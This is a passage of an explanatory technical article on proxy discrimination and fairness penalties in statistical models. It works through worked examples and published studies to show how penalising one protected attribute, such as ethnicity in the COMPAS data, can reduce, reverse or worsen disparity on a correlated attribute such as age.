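# Proxy discrimination between correlated protected attributes, and why a stronger fairness penalty does not always improve fairness measures

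## Protected attributes, proxies and fairness penalties

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models affect different groups of people and how to correct models that are unfair to some of them. Insurers use such models to set premiums, lenders use them to score applicants, and some courts use them to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex or age, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. For example, European law bars insurers from using a customer's sex to set prices.

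Developers commonly correct for unfairness by adding a fairness penalty to the quantity that the model minimises during training. The penalty is a term that grows with the dependence between the predictions and the protected attributes, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength. Raising λ usually makes the predictions fairer. But in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) trained models on data about criminal defendants and found that one fairness measure stopped improving beyond a certain λ, which they attributed to the association between ethnicity and age. Judging that explanation requires a fairly exact understanding of what a proxy is and what the penalty measures.

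### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. The best-known case is redlining, in which lenders and insurers treated customers differently according to where they lived. Because neighbourhoods were segregated, location stood in for ethnicity, and outcomes were discriminatory even where nobody used ethnicity directly.

A model's other inputs can still reveal a protected attribute after it has been removed. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, removed gender and race from the inputs of a classifier for Adult, a standard benchmark dataset. The remaining inputs included marital status, whose categories "husband" and "wife" still largely revealed the gender of married people. Proxies can be harder to spot when several inputs seem to reveal little individually but reveal a great deal together. Tschantz (2022),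 in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language someone speaks at home is a much better guide to whether they are an immigrant when one also knows which country they live in.

The mechanism has a simple formula. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $D$ the protected attribute and $X$ the other inputs, and let $\mu(x,d)$ be the expected outcome for someone with inputs $x$ in group $d$. A model that never receives $D$, and that predicts as accurately as it can from $X$, will predict

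$$\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(D=d\mid X=x).$$

The last factor is a guess at the protected attribute $D$. Accurate prediction from $X$ involves this guess when $X$ and $D$ are associated, even though nobody programmed it in.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, work through an invented health insurance portfolio in which age is a proxy for sex. The women are 35 on average and the men 45, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. Expected claims equal the customer's age, plus 20 for women between 20 and 40 (for pregnancy), minus 10 for men. A woman of 30 therefore costs 50 and a man of 30 costs 20. An insurer that knows customers' ages but not their sex can infer that a 30-year-old has a 0.73 probability of being a woman, so its most accurate price for 30-year-olds of either sex is about 42, which is close to the female price.

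Whether that is discrimination depends on which of many definitions is used. Tschantz surveyed them and found that they combine a handful of separate relationships. One is capacity, which is how well a variable could recreate the protected attribute. Another is use, which is whether the variable affects the prediction. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a statement about capacity, while "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a statement about use. Capacity alone is a very weak criterion, since almost any two interesting variables have some association. Capacity also depends on the population. An association could be strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

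The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower definition in 2020. On Tschantz's reading of it, proxy discrimination happens when a variable is used because of its capacity. This can be deliberate, or it can happen because a standard learning algorithm uses whatever improves accuracy. A rough test for the accidental kind is to hold the protected attribute fixed and see whether the variable still predicts the outcome. If it doesn't, the variable was useful only as a stand-in for the attribute. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, for example, has capacity because it is associated with race. But a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia uses the result for biological reasons, and it would be odd to call that discrimination by proxy.

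Lindholm and colleagues say a pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it charges a customer with given inputs the same price in any two portfolios that differ only in how $X$ and $D$ are related. The two portfolios must have the same mix of $X$, the same mix of $D$ and the same claims behaviour given both. The accurate price above fails this test because its last factor changes with the portfolio. Replacing that factor with each group's overall share, $P(D=d)$, gives a rule that passes. With equal numbers of men and women, the 30-year-old now pays 35. The new price is less accurate, with a mean squared error of 218 instead of 197, compared with 100 for a price that uses sex openly.

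*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) restates two conditions that must hold for proxy discrimination to matter in practice: the protected attribute must have a real effect on the expected outcome, and the other inputs must be informative about the attribute. The sickle-cell test again raises no problem, because race adds nothing once the test result is known. The definitions give different answers in mixed cases such as smoking, which is associated with sex and also damages health in its own right. Smoking passes the rough test above because it still predicts claims among men alone and among women alone. A price that leaves out sex may still fail the portfolio test, because part of the weight on smoking comes from using it to infer sex. The portfolio test seems more useful for questions about penalties, since it allows one variable to be partly a legitimate predictor and partly a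 proxy.

### Protected attributes as proxies for each other, and the COMPAS data

A proxy can itself be a protected attribute. In the health insurance example, age stood in for sex. Age can also stand in for ethnicity wherever ethnic groups have different age profiles, as they often do when they differ in migration history or birth rates. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* that the association need not be causal and can simply reflect who happens to be in the data.

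The main dataset for the question of ethnicity and age concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe developed to estimate, from a survey, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that it rated African-American defendants as high risk significantly more often than white defendants, and that African-American men were the most likely to be wrongly rated high risk. Northpointe maintained that the tool was race-neutral. ProPublica's records have since become a benchmark for fairness research.

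Lee and colleagues train their own models to predict whether each defendant reoffended within two years, rather than to predict the COMPAS score. They treat sex, ethnicity (in four categories) and age as protected. Their training set holds about 5,000 people, which is small once split by all three attributes. The reoffending label is also flawed because records miss reoffenders who were not caught, a problem Tschantz raises about parole data in general.

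Ethnicity and age are clearly associated in these data. Lee and colleagues compared median ages across the ethnic groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank-based test for differences between groups, and obtained a p-value of about $6\times10^{-46}$. They interpreted this as a strong association, which goes a little too far because a p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample. The result leaves no reasonable doubt that an association exists, but it doesn't measure how well one could guess a defendant's ethnicity from their age. Their other dataset covers 100,000 motor insurance policies, with sex and region of residence as the protected attributes (region because it may be a proxy for race or social class). A test of association on that dataset gave a p-value of 0.60, which is no evidence that sex and region are dependent.

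Age in the COMPAS data is also a mixed case. The model that Lee and colleagues trained without a fairness penalty predicted much lower reoffending rates for older African-American men than for younger ones, and it showed similar declines with age in other groups. Age therefore seems to predict reoffending within ethnic groups, though it may also reveal information about ethnicity.

### Demographic parity and its measures

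The fairness criterion behind these penalties is demographic parity. It holds when the predictions $\hat Y$ are statistically independent of a protected attribute $S$:

$$P(\hat Y\in B\mid S)=P(\hat Y\in B)\quad\text{for every set of values } B.$$

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions, not just the same average. It ignores whether the predictions are right, so it is not the standard behind ProPublica's complaint about wrong high-risk ratings. It also differs from avoiding proxy discrimination, as Lindholm and colleagues proved by showing that a price can satisfy either one and violate the other.

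With several protected attributes, joint demographic parity requires the predictions to be independent of all the attributes taken together, $\hat Y\perp(S_1,\dots,S_d)$, and hence of every combination of them. Joint parity implies parity on each attribute, but the converse is false. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women, and a model predicts a risk of 0.6 for young men and older women and 0.4 for everyone else. Men average 0.5, and so do women, the young and the old. The model looks fair on each attribute alone, even though young men and young women get different predictions. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering in 2018.

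Real models rarely satisfy parity exactly, so one needs to measure how far off they are. The plainest measure is the difference in group means: the average prediction for one group minus the average for another. With more than two groups there are many such differences, and UF condenses them into one number, the share of the variance of predictions that lies between the averages of protected groups:

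$$\mathrm{UF}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[\hat Y\mid S_1,\dots,S_d]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

UF runs from 0, when all groups have the same average prediction, to 1, when predictions vary only between groups. A UF of 0 does not guarantee parity. If one group always receives a prediction of 0.5, and another receives 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, UF is 0, but a court that detains everyone above 0.7 will detain people from only the second group.

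The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) catches cases like that, because it compares whole distributions. For each group $s$, with share $\pi_s$ of the population, one computes how far the group's distribution of predictions lies from the overall distribution, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\sum_s \pi_s\, D_{KL}\big(P(\hat Y\mid S=s)\,\|\,P(\hat Y)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

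If there are several protected attributes, $s$ runs over their combinations. A lower JSD is fairer, and zero means that all the groups have identical distributions. A continuous attribute such as age has too many values to treat each one as a group, so Lee and colleagues split age into three bands of roughly equal size before they compute the JSD. The JSD then doesn't measure differences within a band.

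Distance covariance (dCov) needs no bands, which makes it convenient as a penalty. The idea is to look at pairs of people. If pairs who are far apart in age also tend to have predictions that are unusually far apart, age and the predictions are dependent. Ordinary covariance looks only for a straight-line relationship, and it can be zero for a model that gives high predictions to both the youngest and the oldest. Distance covariance is zero only when the variables are independent. Formally,

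$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat Y,S)=\int \big|\varphi_{\hat Y,S}(t,u)-\varphi_{\hat Y}(t)\,\varphi_S(u)\big|^2\,w(t,u)\,dt\,du,$$

where each $\varphi$ is a characteristic function, a transform that encodes a whole distribution, and $w$ is a fixed positive weight. The joint function equals the product of the two separate ones exactly when the variables are independent, so the integral adds up the departures from independence. With a sample of $n$ people the calculation goes back to pairs:

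$$\widetilde{\mathrm{dCov}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}B_{ij}.$$

$A_{ij}$ is the distance between the predictions for persons $i$ and $j$, adjusted for how far each person's prediction typically is from everyone else's. $B_{ij}$ is the same quantity for their attributes. The estimate can be slightly below zero by chance when there is little or no dependence. For several attributes at once, Lee and colleagues use two extensions, joint distance covariance (JdCov) and concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov).

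These measures don't always agree, and a small example from Lindholm and colleagues shows why. It has one input $X$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two groups, $D=0$ and $D=1$. A customer's chance of being in group 1 equals $X$, and expected costs are $\tfrac12+X+D$. An insurer that leaves out $D$ will charge $\tfrac12+2X$. This doubles the weight on $X$, and the added weight is the proxy effect. Averaging over the groups in fixed proportions avoids proxy discrimination and gives a price of $1+X$. Lindholm and colleagues calculate a UF of 1/3 for the first price; the other values follow from the definitions above, with natural logarithms for the JSD.

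| Measure | Price that leaves out $D$: $\tfrac12+2X$ | Price without proxy discrimination: $1+X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in group means | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| UF | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| JSD | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| dCov² | 0.067 | 0.033 |

Removing the proxy effect halves both the gap between the groups and the squared distance covariance, but it leaves UF and JSD unchanged. The new pricing shrinks every price difference between customers by the same factor, so the two groups overlap as much as before. Whether fairness appears to improve therefore depends on the measure used.

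### The penalised objective and the choice of λ

Training with a fairness penalty means choosing the model parameters $\Theta$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal L(\hat y_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\psi(\hat y,s_1,\dots,s_d).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss, the average error of the predictions $\hat y_i$ against the true outcomes $y_i$. For a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the true outcome. The second part is the penalty $\psi$, for example a distance covariance, calculated from the predictions and the protected attributes $s_1,\dots,s_d$ of everyone in the training sample. The developer therefore needs the protected attributes during training, even if the finished model never takes them as inputs.

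At λ = 0, the model is trained only for accuracy. At very large λ, the penalty outweighs the loss, and the easiest solution is a model that predicts the same value for everybody, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless. The sensible range in between depends on the data, because distance covariance changes with the units of the predictions and attributes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with values about the size of the unpenalised model's loss divided by its penalty. They then train a model at each of a series of λ values, record accuracy and fairness on validation data, and pick a compromise. They use the JSD to guide the choice, since UF depends only on averages and the results of significance tests depend on sample size.

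This procedure is easiest when the fairness curve is monotone, meaning that the fairness measure never worsens as λ grows. A developer who has to meet a fairness target can then raise λ until the model meets it. If the curve is not monotone, a higher λ may reduce accuracy without improving fairness, or even make fairness worse.

There is a good reason to expect a monotone curve. Let $a<b$ be two penalty strengths, and let $L_a,\psi_a$ and $L_b,\psi_b$ be the loss and the penalty of the best model at each. Each model is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

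$$L_a+a\psi_a\le L_b+a\psi_b,\qquad L_b+b\psi_b\le L_a+b\psi_a.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves $(b-a)(\psi_b-\psi_a)\le 0$. Since $b$ is larger than $a$, the penalty $\psi_b$ cannot exceed $\psi_a$. The proof requires no assumption about the protected attributes, so it holds however closely ethnicity and age are associated. It does require that training finds the best model at each λ, and it applies only to the penalty on the training data. Developers usually choose λ from curves of a different quantity, such as the JSD on validation data for a neural network whose training stopped early.

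## How information about one attribute survives a penalty on another

The proof that a penalty never rises as λ increases applies only to the quantity being penalised. If a developer penalises only dependence on ethnicity, the proof does not limit how dependence on age changes, however closely the two attributes are associated. A small example with invented numbers shows most of the possibilities.

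### A counted example

Suppose a dataset has 100 people from an ethnic minority, 60 of them young and 40 old, and 100 from the majority, 40 of them young and 60 old. In both groups, 60% of the young and 30% of the old reoffend. An accurate model then gives every young person a score of 0.6 and every old person 0.3. The average score is 0.48 for the minority and 0.42 for the majority. This gap comes entirely from age, since ethnicity has no effect of its own on the score.

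The developer can close the ethnic gap by subtracting 0.03 from every minority score and adding 0.03 to every majority score. Both groups now average 0.45. The young average 0.594 (60 people at 0.57 and 40 at 0.63) and the old average 0.306, so the age gap has fallen only from 0.300 to 0.288. Two people of the same age but different ethnicity, who previously got the same score, now get scores that differ by 0.06.

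The age gap falls slightly because the young include more minority members, whose scores went down, and the old include more majority members, whose scores went up. Within each ethnic group, the young still score 0.30 more than the old.

Equal averages do not guarantee demographic parity. The corrected scores reveal ethnicity perfectly, because 0.27 and 0.57 occur only in the minority and 0.33 and 0.63 only in the majority. Even full parity on ethnicity would not remove the age gap. Suppose the developer gives 0.3 to the 40 old people in the minority, 0.6 to a random 40 of the young ones, and 0.45 to the other 20. In the majority, all 40 young people get 0.6, a random 40 of the old get 0.3, and the other 20 get 0.45. The two ethnic groups then have identical distributions of scores, but the young still average 0.57 and the old 0.33.

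The result is very different if age is the model's only input, because the model then has only two scores, $a$ for the young and $b$ for the old. The minority's average score is $0.6a+0.4b$ and the majority's is $0.4a+0.6b$, a difference of $0.2(a-b)$. Closing the ethnic gap therefore requires $a=b$. Everyone then gets a score of 0.45, which removes the age gap but also makes the model useless.

Many real models fall between these extremes because they don't receive ethnicity but their inputs partly reveal it. Suppose that 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in district A, and everyone else lives in district B. Within each ethnic group, district is unrelated to both age and reoffending. Age and district together then predict ethnicity fairly well. The probability of belonging to the minority is 0.86 for a young person in A, 0.73 for an old person in A, 0.27 for a young person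 in B and 0.14 for an old person in B. The most accurate way to close the ethnic gap is to subtract a multiple of this probability from the score, and the linear derivation below shows why. The table compares the three sets of inputs after the correction.

| Inputs | Scores of the young | Scores of the old | Age gap | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and ethnicity | 0.57 (minority), 0.63 (majority) | 0.27 (minority), 0.33 (majority) | 0.288 | 0.0009 |
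| Age and district | 0.54 (A), 0.64 (B) | 0.26 (A), 0.36 (B) | 0.268 | 0.0024 |
| Age only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.0225 |

District does not help predict reoffending once age is known, and the original model did not use it. After the correction, district changes a person's score by 0.09. The correction was meant to lower minority members' risk scores, but it lowers the scores of everyone in A, including 20 majority members, and raises the scores of the 20 minority members who live in B.

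Within each district, the difference in scores between young and old has also shrunk, from 0.30 to 0.28. This is because youth is weak evidence of belonging to the minority, so reducing the difference between ages also reduces the difference between ethnic groups. With better proxies for ethnicity, the model can narrow the ethnic gap while reducing the age gap less.

### The linear case

For a linear model with squared error, one can work out exactly how a penalty on one attribute affects another. Let $x$ be the inputs, $y$ the outcome, $s_1$ the attribute that the penalty covers and $s_2$ the attribute that it leaves out, all with their means subtracted. The prediction is $\hat y=x^\top\beta$, and training minimises

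$$E\big[(y-x^\top\beta)^2\big]+\lambda\,\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y,s_1)^2.$$

Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, $a_1$ for their covariances with $s_1$, and $c_1$ for the covariance of the final prediction with $s_1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Sigma\beta=\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)-\lambda c_1a_1.$$

Multiplying by $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}$ turns this into a statement about predictions:

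$$\hat y=\hat y_0-\lambda c_1\,\hat s_1,\qquad \hat s_1=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}a_1.$$

Here $\hat y_0$ is the prediction of the model without a penalty, and $\hat s_1$ is the best linear guess at the penalised attribute from the inputs. So the corrected model is the original model minus a multiple of a guess at ethnicity. This guess appears without the developer asking for it, because the way to reduce the covariance with $s_1$ that adds least to the prediction error is to change the predictions most for the people whose inputs are most informative about $s_1$.

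Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the covariances of the original prediction with the two attributes. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the two guesses $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$, that is, of the parts of the attributes that the inputs can linearly predict. Its entries are $k_{11}$, $k_{12}$ and $k_{22}$. The part of an attribute that the inputs cannot linearly predict is uncorrelated with every input, so $\hat s_1$ has covariance $k_{11}$ with $s_1$ and $k_{12}$ with $s_2$. Taking the covariance of the corrected prediction with each attribute then gives $c_1=d_1-\lambda c_1k_{11}$ and $c_2=d_2-\lambda c_1k_{12}$, and therefore

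$$c_1=\frac{d_1}{1+\lambda k_{11}},\qquad c_2=d_2-\frac{\lambda k_{12}\,d_1}{1+\lambda k_{11}}.$$

The covariance with the penalised attribute shrinks steadily towards zero and never changes sign. The covariance with the other attribute behaves differently, as one can see by eliminating λ:

$$c_2=d_2-\frac{k_{12}}{k_{11}}\,(d_1-c_1).$$

Each unit of covariance that the penalty removes from ethnicity takes $k_{12}/k_{11}$ units away from age. This ratio is a kind of exchange rate, and nothing makes it stop at the point where the age disparity reaches zero. The entry $k_{22}$ doesn't appear, because nothing in the objective pushes on age directly. (A penalty on both attributes would add such a push.)

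The formulas give the same results as the counted example. Minority membership and youth are coded as 1, and everything else as 0. Each attribute splits the population in half, so a covariance is a quarter of the corresponding gap, which gives $d_1=0.015$ and $d_2=0.075$. The value of $k_{12}$ is 0.05 in all three versions. If ethnicity is an input, $k_{11}$ is 0.25, and $c_2$ tends to $0.075-0.05\times0.015/0.25=0.072$, an age gap of 0.288. With age and district as inputs, $k_{11}$ is 0.094 and the age gap ends at 0.268. With age alone, $k_{11}$ is 0.01 and $c_2$ goes to zero. The added squared error at full correction is $d_1^2/k_{11}$, so halving $k_{11}$ doubles it.

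It is tempting to read $k_{12}$ as the association between the two attributes, but it is really an association between two guesses. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the parts of the attributes that the inputs cannot predict, then

$$k_{12}=\operatorname{Cov}(s_1,s_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(e_1,e_2).$$

Suppose ethnicity and age are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the only input is their sum. A count of past police stops could behave roughly like this if being young and belonging to the minority both raise it. The best guess of either attribute is half the sum, so $k_{11}$ and $k_{12}$ are both 0.5, and the exchange rate is 1 even though the attributes are uncorrelated. Conversely, correlated attributes have a $k_{12}$ of zero if the inputs contain no information about one of them. $k_{12}$ and the correlation must agree only in special cases, such as when one of the attributes is itself an input.

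This weakens any argument that infers a spillover directly from an association between attributes. The Kruskal–Wallis test that Lee and colleagues ran on the COMPAS data examines only the attributes, but $k_{12}$ also depends on the model's inputs.

Some methods clean the inputs instead of penalising the prediction, but information about other attributes survives there too. Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, describe a common first step in which each input is regressed on the protected attributes and only the remainder is kept. If a developer does this for ethnicity alone in the counted example, the age input keeps 96% of its covariance with age. The cleaning can also fail for ethnicity itself. Scutari and colleagues point out that the experiments for an influential 2018 method used regularised regression for this step. Regularisation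 shrinks the estimated link between inputs and attributes, so the remainder stays correlated with the attributes, and stronger regularisation leaves more of that correlation.

### Benefit, overshoot and harm

The three cases below are constructed for illustration, not estimated from data. In all of them $k_{11}=1$ and $d_1=0.4$, so the covariance with the penalised attribute follows the same path. They differ only in $k_{12}$ and the starting covariance $d_2$.

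| λ | $c_1$, all cases | $c_2$, benefit ($k_{12}=0.5$, $d_2=0.3$) | $c_2$, overshoot ($k_{12}=0.5$, $d_2=0.05$) | $c_2$, harm ($k_{12}=-0.5$, $d_2=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| limit as λ grows | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 |

A positive $c_1$ means higher predictions for the minority, and a positive $c_2$ means higher predictions for the young. In the benefit case, inputs that suggest minority membership also suggest youth. Lowering the predictions of people who look like minority members therefore lowers those of the young too, which improves age fairness without a separate penalty on age. However large λ gets, though, a third of the original covariance with age remains.

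The overshoot case has the same inputs but starts with very little age disparity. The correction for ethnicity still lowers the predictions of people who look young. At λ = 1/3 the covariance with age is exactly zero. At λ = 1 it has returned to its original size with the opposite sign, so older people now get higher predictions, and the disparity keeps growing as λ increases further. A developer who plots the size of the age disparity against λ will see it fall and then rise, even though the ethnic disparity shrinks throughout and training works perfectly.

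In the harm case, inputs that suggest minority membership also suggest *older* age. Lowering predictions for people with these inputs mostly lowers them for older people, whose predictions were already slightly lower. The age disparity grows from the start and ends at five times its original size.

Closing one gap can just as easily widen another when averages are taken over individual people. Suppose the minority has 40 young and 60 old members, the majority has 60 young and 40 old, and some other factor adds 0.1 to every minority score. The minority then averages 0.52 and the majority 0.48. Lowering every minority score by 0.02 and raising every majority score by 0.02 closes that gap but widens the age gap from 0.280 to 0.288.

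The limit of the formula is the least-squares solution for a model whose group averages must be equal. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, a 2021 paper, derives this solution.

The correction term in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* equals the multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}a_1$ derived above in the limit $\lambda \to \infty$.

That limit removes a fairly narrow kind of information. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting a concept from a model's internal data, proves that data has zero covariance with an attribute exactly when no linear predictor can recover the attribute from it. Nonlinear recovery remains possible, as in the counted example, where the scores revealed everyone's ethnicity even though the averages were equal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds that many transformations achieve zero covariance. They can preserve different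 amounts of other information, including information about a second protected attribute. Distance covariance is a stricter penalty, but a strict penalty on one attribute can still leave a large gap on another, as the example with full parity on ethnicity shows.

### How much protection an association gives

The strength of the association between two attributes limits how much information about one can survive a penalty on the other. *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where developers cannot observe a protected attribute such as race and penalise related features instead. Age is one of its examples, because Black and Hispanic prisoners in the United States are younger on average than other prisoners.

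Their theorem treats each standardised variable as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If a prediction is at right angles to one attribute, and that attribute has correlation $r$ with another, then the prediction's correlation with the other attribute must satisfy

$$-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\le\;\rho\;\le\;\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Zhao and colleagues present this as a reason for optimism. That is justified when $r$ is close to 1, but the bound is very loose for weaker associations. If the correlation between the attributes is 0.9, the prediction can still have a correlation of up to 0.44 with the unpenalised attribute. If it is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.87. To guarantee that the prediction's correlation with the unpenalised attribute is below 0.1, the attributes would need a correlation of about 0.995.

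In the counted example, ethnicity and youth have a correlation of 0.2, so the bound is 0.98. When the model receives ethnicity, its corrected score has a correlation of exactly that size with age. A moderate association between ethnicity and age is therefore enough for a correction to change how the score relates to age, but far too weak for the correction to make the model fair on age.

### Corrected models infer the attribute

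The linear derivation predicts that a model without access to ethnicity will respond to an ethnicity penalty by estimating ethnicity. Researchers have found the same behavior in much more complicated models.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton and colleagues examined methods that use a protected attribute during training to produce a model that never receives it. They argued that such a model can still treat groups differently if its inputs are correlated with the attribute, although many people believed it could not. If the inputs determine the attribute completely, a flexible enough model can do anything it could do with direct access to the attribute. If they reveal it only partly, the correction discriminates *within* groups, as it did against the majority members living in district A. In one synthetic experiment, the corrected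 classifier discriminated by hair length, which was a proxy for gender. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for a given limit on the gap between groups, the most accurate classifier uses a separate cutoff for each group. They concluded that using the attribute openly is better than using it covertly.

Their experiments did not establish how often this happens inside real neural networks. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues tested it in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They took 72 pairs of labels, with one label in each pair to predict and one to protect. For each pair, they trained an image classifier at 12 strengths of a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' average outputs. They then froze each network and checked how accurately a linear classifier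 could recover the protected label from the network's last layer.

The protected attribute generally became easier to recover as the penalty grew. The rank correlation between penalty strength λ and recovery accuracy was positive for 71 of the 72 pairs and statistically significant for 62. When the network predicted "attractive" and the protected label was "male", recovery accuracy rose from about 90% to 98%. The network separated men and women more internally even as the gap in its outputs shrank. With a smaller network and a penalty on the absolute gap, the pattern was significant less often.

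To find out whether the networks made use of this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a model that does so by design. It has two outputs, or heads, on a shared network: $f$ predicts the target and $g$ predicts the protected attribute. A weighted sum gives the final score:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1g(x)+a_2.$$

Apart from the constant, this has the same form as the linear solution $\hat y_0-\lambda c_1\hat s_1$. With suitable weights, it matched the penalised networks' decisions about as closely as networks retrained from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's $g$ with the typical value for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the fairest models predicting "attractive", while retraining alone changed roughly 7%. Where the penalty had barely reduced the gap, as for "smiling", few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

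This is strong evidence for the mechanism in these networks, but photographs are a favourable setting for it because gender is usually visible in a face. A table of criminal records contains much weaker clues to ethnicity. Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some methods behave this way on some datasets. Their results support the guess $\hat s_1$, but they tracked only the attribute they were correcting, so the results provide little evidence about the size or direction of the spillover onto other attributes.

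A side result from Lohaus and colleagues helps explain why fairness curves stall. In the "attractive" task, the penalised networks got stuck at a gap of about 0.1 in the rate of positive decisions. When the researchers required an 80% cut in the original gap, the penalty achieved it for only one of eight target labels. The two-headed model achieved it for all eight, and its heads merge into a network with the same architecture as the penalised one. So fairer solutions existed, but training with the penalty didn't reach them. The penalty covered a single yes-or-no attribute, so a curve can flatten without a second protected attribute in the penalty.

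A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, forbids different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that penalised networks do much the same thing by inferring these attributes, and are likely to be unlawful in many American settings.

### Later proofs and methods

Theory has since caught up with these experiments. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, credit a 2023 proof for yes-or-no decisions and extend the result to numerical predictions under squared error. They consider two groups and a model that doesn't receive the group label. Under mild conditions, the most accurate prediction that satisfies demographic parity depends on a person's inputs only through two numbers. One is the ordinary best prediction. The other is

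$$\Delta(x)\propto\frac{P(S=1\mid x)}{P(S=1)}-\frac{P(S=2\mid x)}{P(S=2)},$$

which measures how strongly the inputs point to one group or the other. Inferring the attribute is therefore part of the best possible solution, and better training would not get rid of it.

Divol and Gaucher also prove that such corrections change how people are ranked within their own group. If the original model violates parity and no one's group can be determined with certainty from the inputs, every prediction rule that satisfies parity must place some people behind members of their own group whom the original model ranked lower. Models that receive the attribute can avoid this.

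Developers mostly use a finite penalty rather than exact parity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. Its objective is squared error plus λ times a measure of unfairness, and Δ appears again in the solution. With one of the paper's penalties, which grows with the squared distance between the two distributions, the solution pairs people whose inputs point to opposite groups and pulls their predictions together. The person whose inputs are more revealing moves further. For example, if the original predictions are 0.6 and 0.4, and Δ is three times as large for the first person as for the second, a very strong penalty brings both to 0.45. Age can enter Δ whenever it helps to distinguish the ethnic groups, so the lever from the linear case also exists here.

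Their other penalty counts how many people receive different predictions, and it enforces parity for only a subset of people. Two developers who penalise the same attribute can therefore change the predictions of quite different people. Generali Lince and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of guessing each person's group and then applying a correction designed for known groups. In their demonstration, this left the original gap in place.

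With several protected attributes, the correction uses several guesses. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat every combination, such as young minority women, as a group of its own. For demographic parity, their optimal rule simplifies to a positive decision whenever

$$P(Y=1\mid x)>c+\sum_m w_m\,P(S=m\mid x),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cutoff and the weights $w_m$ depend on how much unfairness the developer tolerates. Each person gets an individual cutoff, which depends on the probability of belonging to each group. If the model receives the attributes, this reduces to one cutoff per group. Yang and colleagues tested the rule on COMPAS with race and gender, and found a larger difference between models with and without access to the attributes than on the bigger Adult dataset. They suspect that COMPAS is too small for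 good estimates of the group probabilities.

Poor guesses of the attribute matter most when the fairness target is strict. In simulations for *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), models that used the attribute and models that didn't had similar errors at loose targets. As the target tightened, error grew sharply for the models without the attribute and stayed fairly stable for those with it. In the linear case, a full correction also adds more error when the inputs reveal little about the attribute, because the added error is $d_1^2/k_{11}$ and $k_{11}$ is then small.

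Some developers now deliberately build a guess of the protected attribute into their models. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, merges a classifier with a group predictor using the method Lohaus and colleagues proposed. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates the protected attribute explicitly and caps the share of explained variance that comes from the estimate. When the guess is explicit, a developer can check which inputs drive it, including whether age is one of them.

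Work on concept erasure has begun to test whether erasing one concept affects others. *MANCE* (2026) erases the label "male" from a model's internal representation, then checks the five other labels most correlated with "male" and the five least correlated. The correlated labels are harder to preserve because they are partial proxies for "male". *MANCE* reports results for both sets because a method can leave the least correlated labels intact and still badly damage the most correlated ones.

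## Experiments that correct one attribute and measure another

In theory, correcting a model for ethnicity can reduce, reverse or enlarge its age disparity. Experiments that correct for one attribute and measure disparity across another show how often each outcome occurs and whether an association between the attributes explains it.

### Why developers correct for some attributes and ignore others

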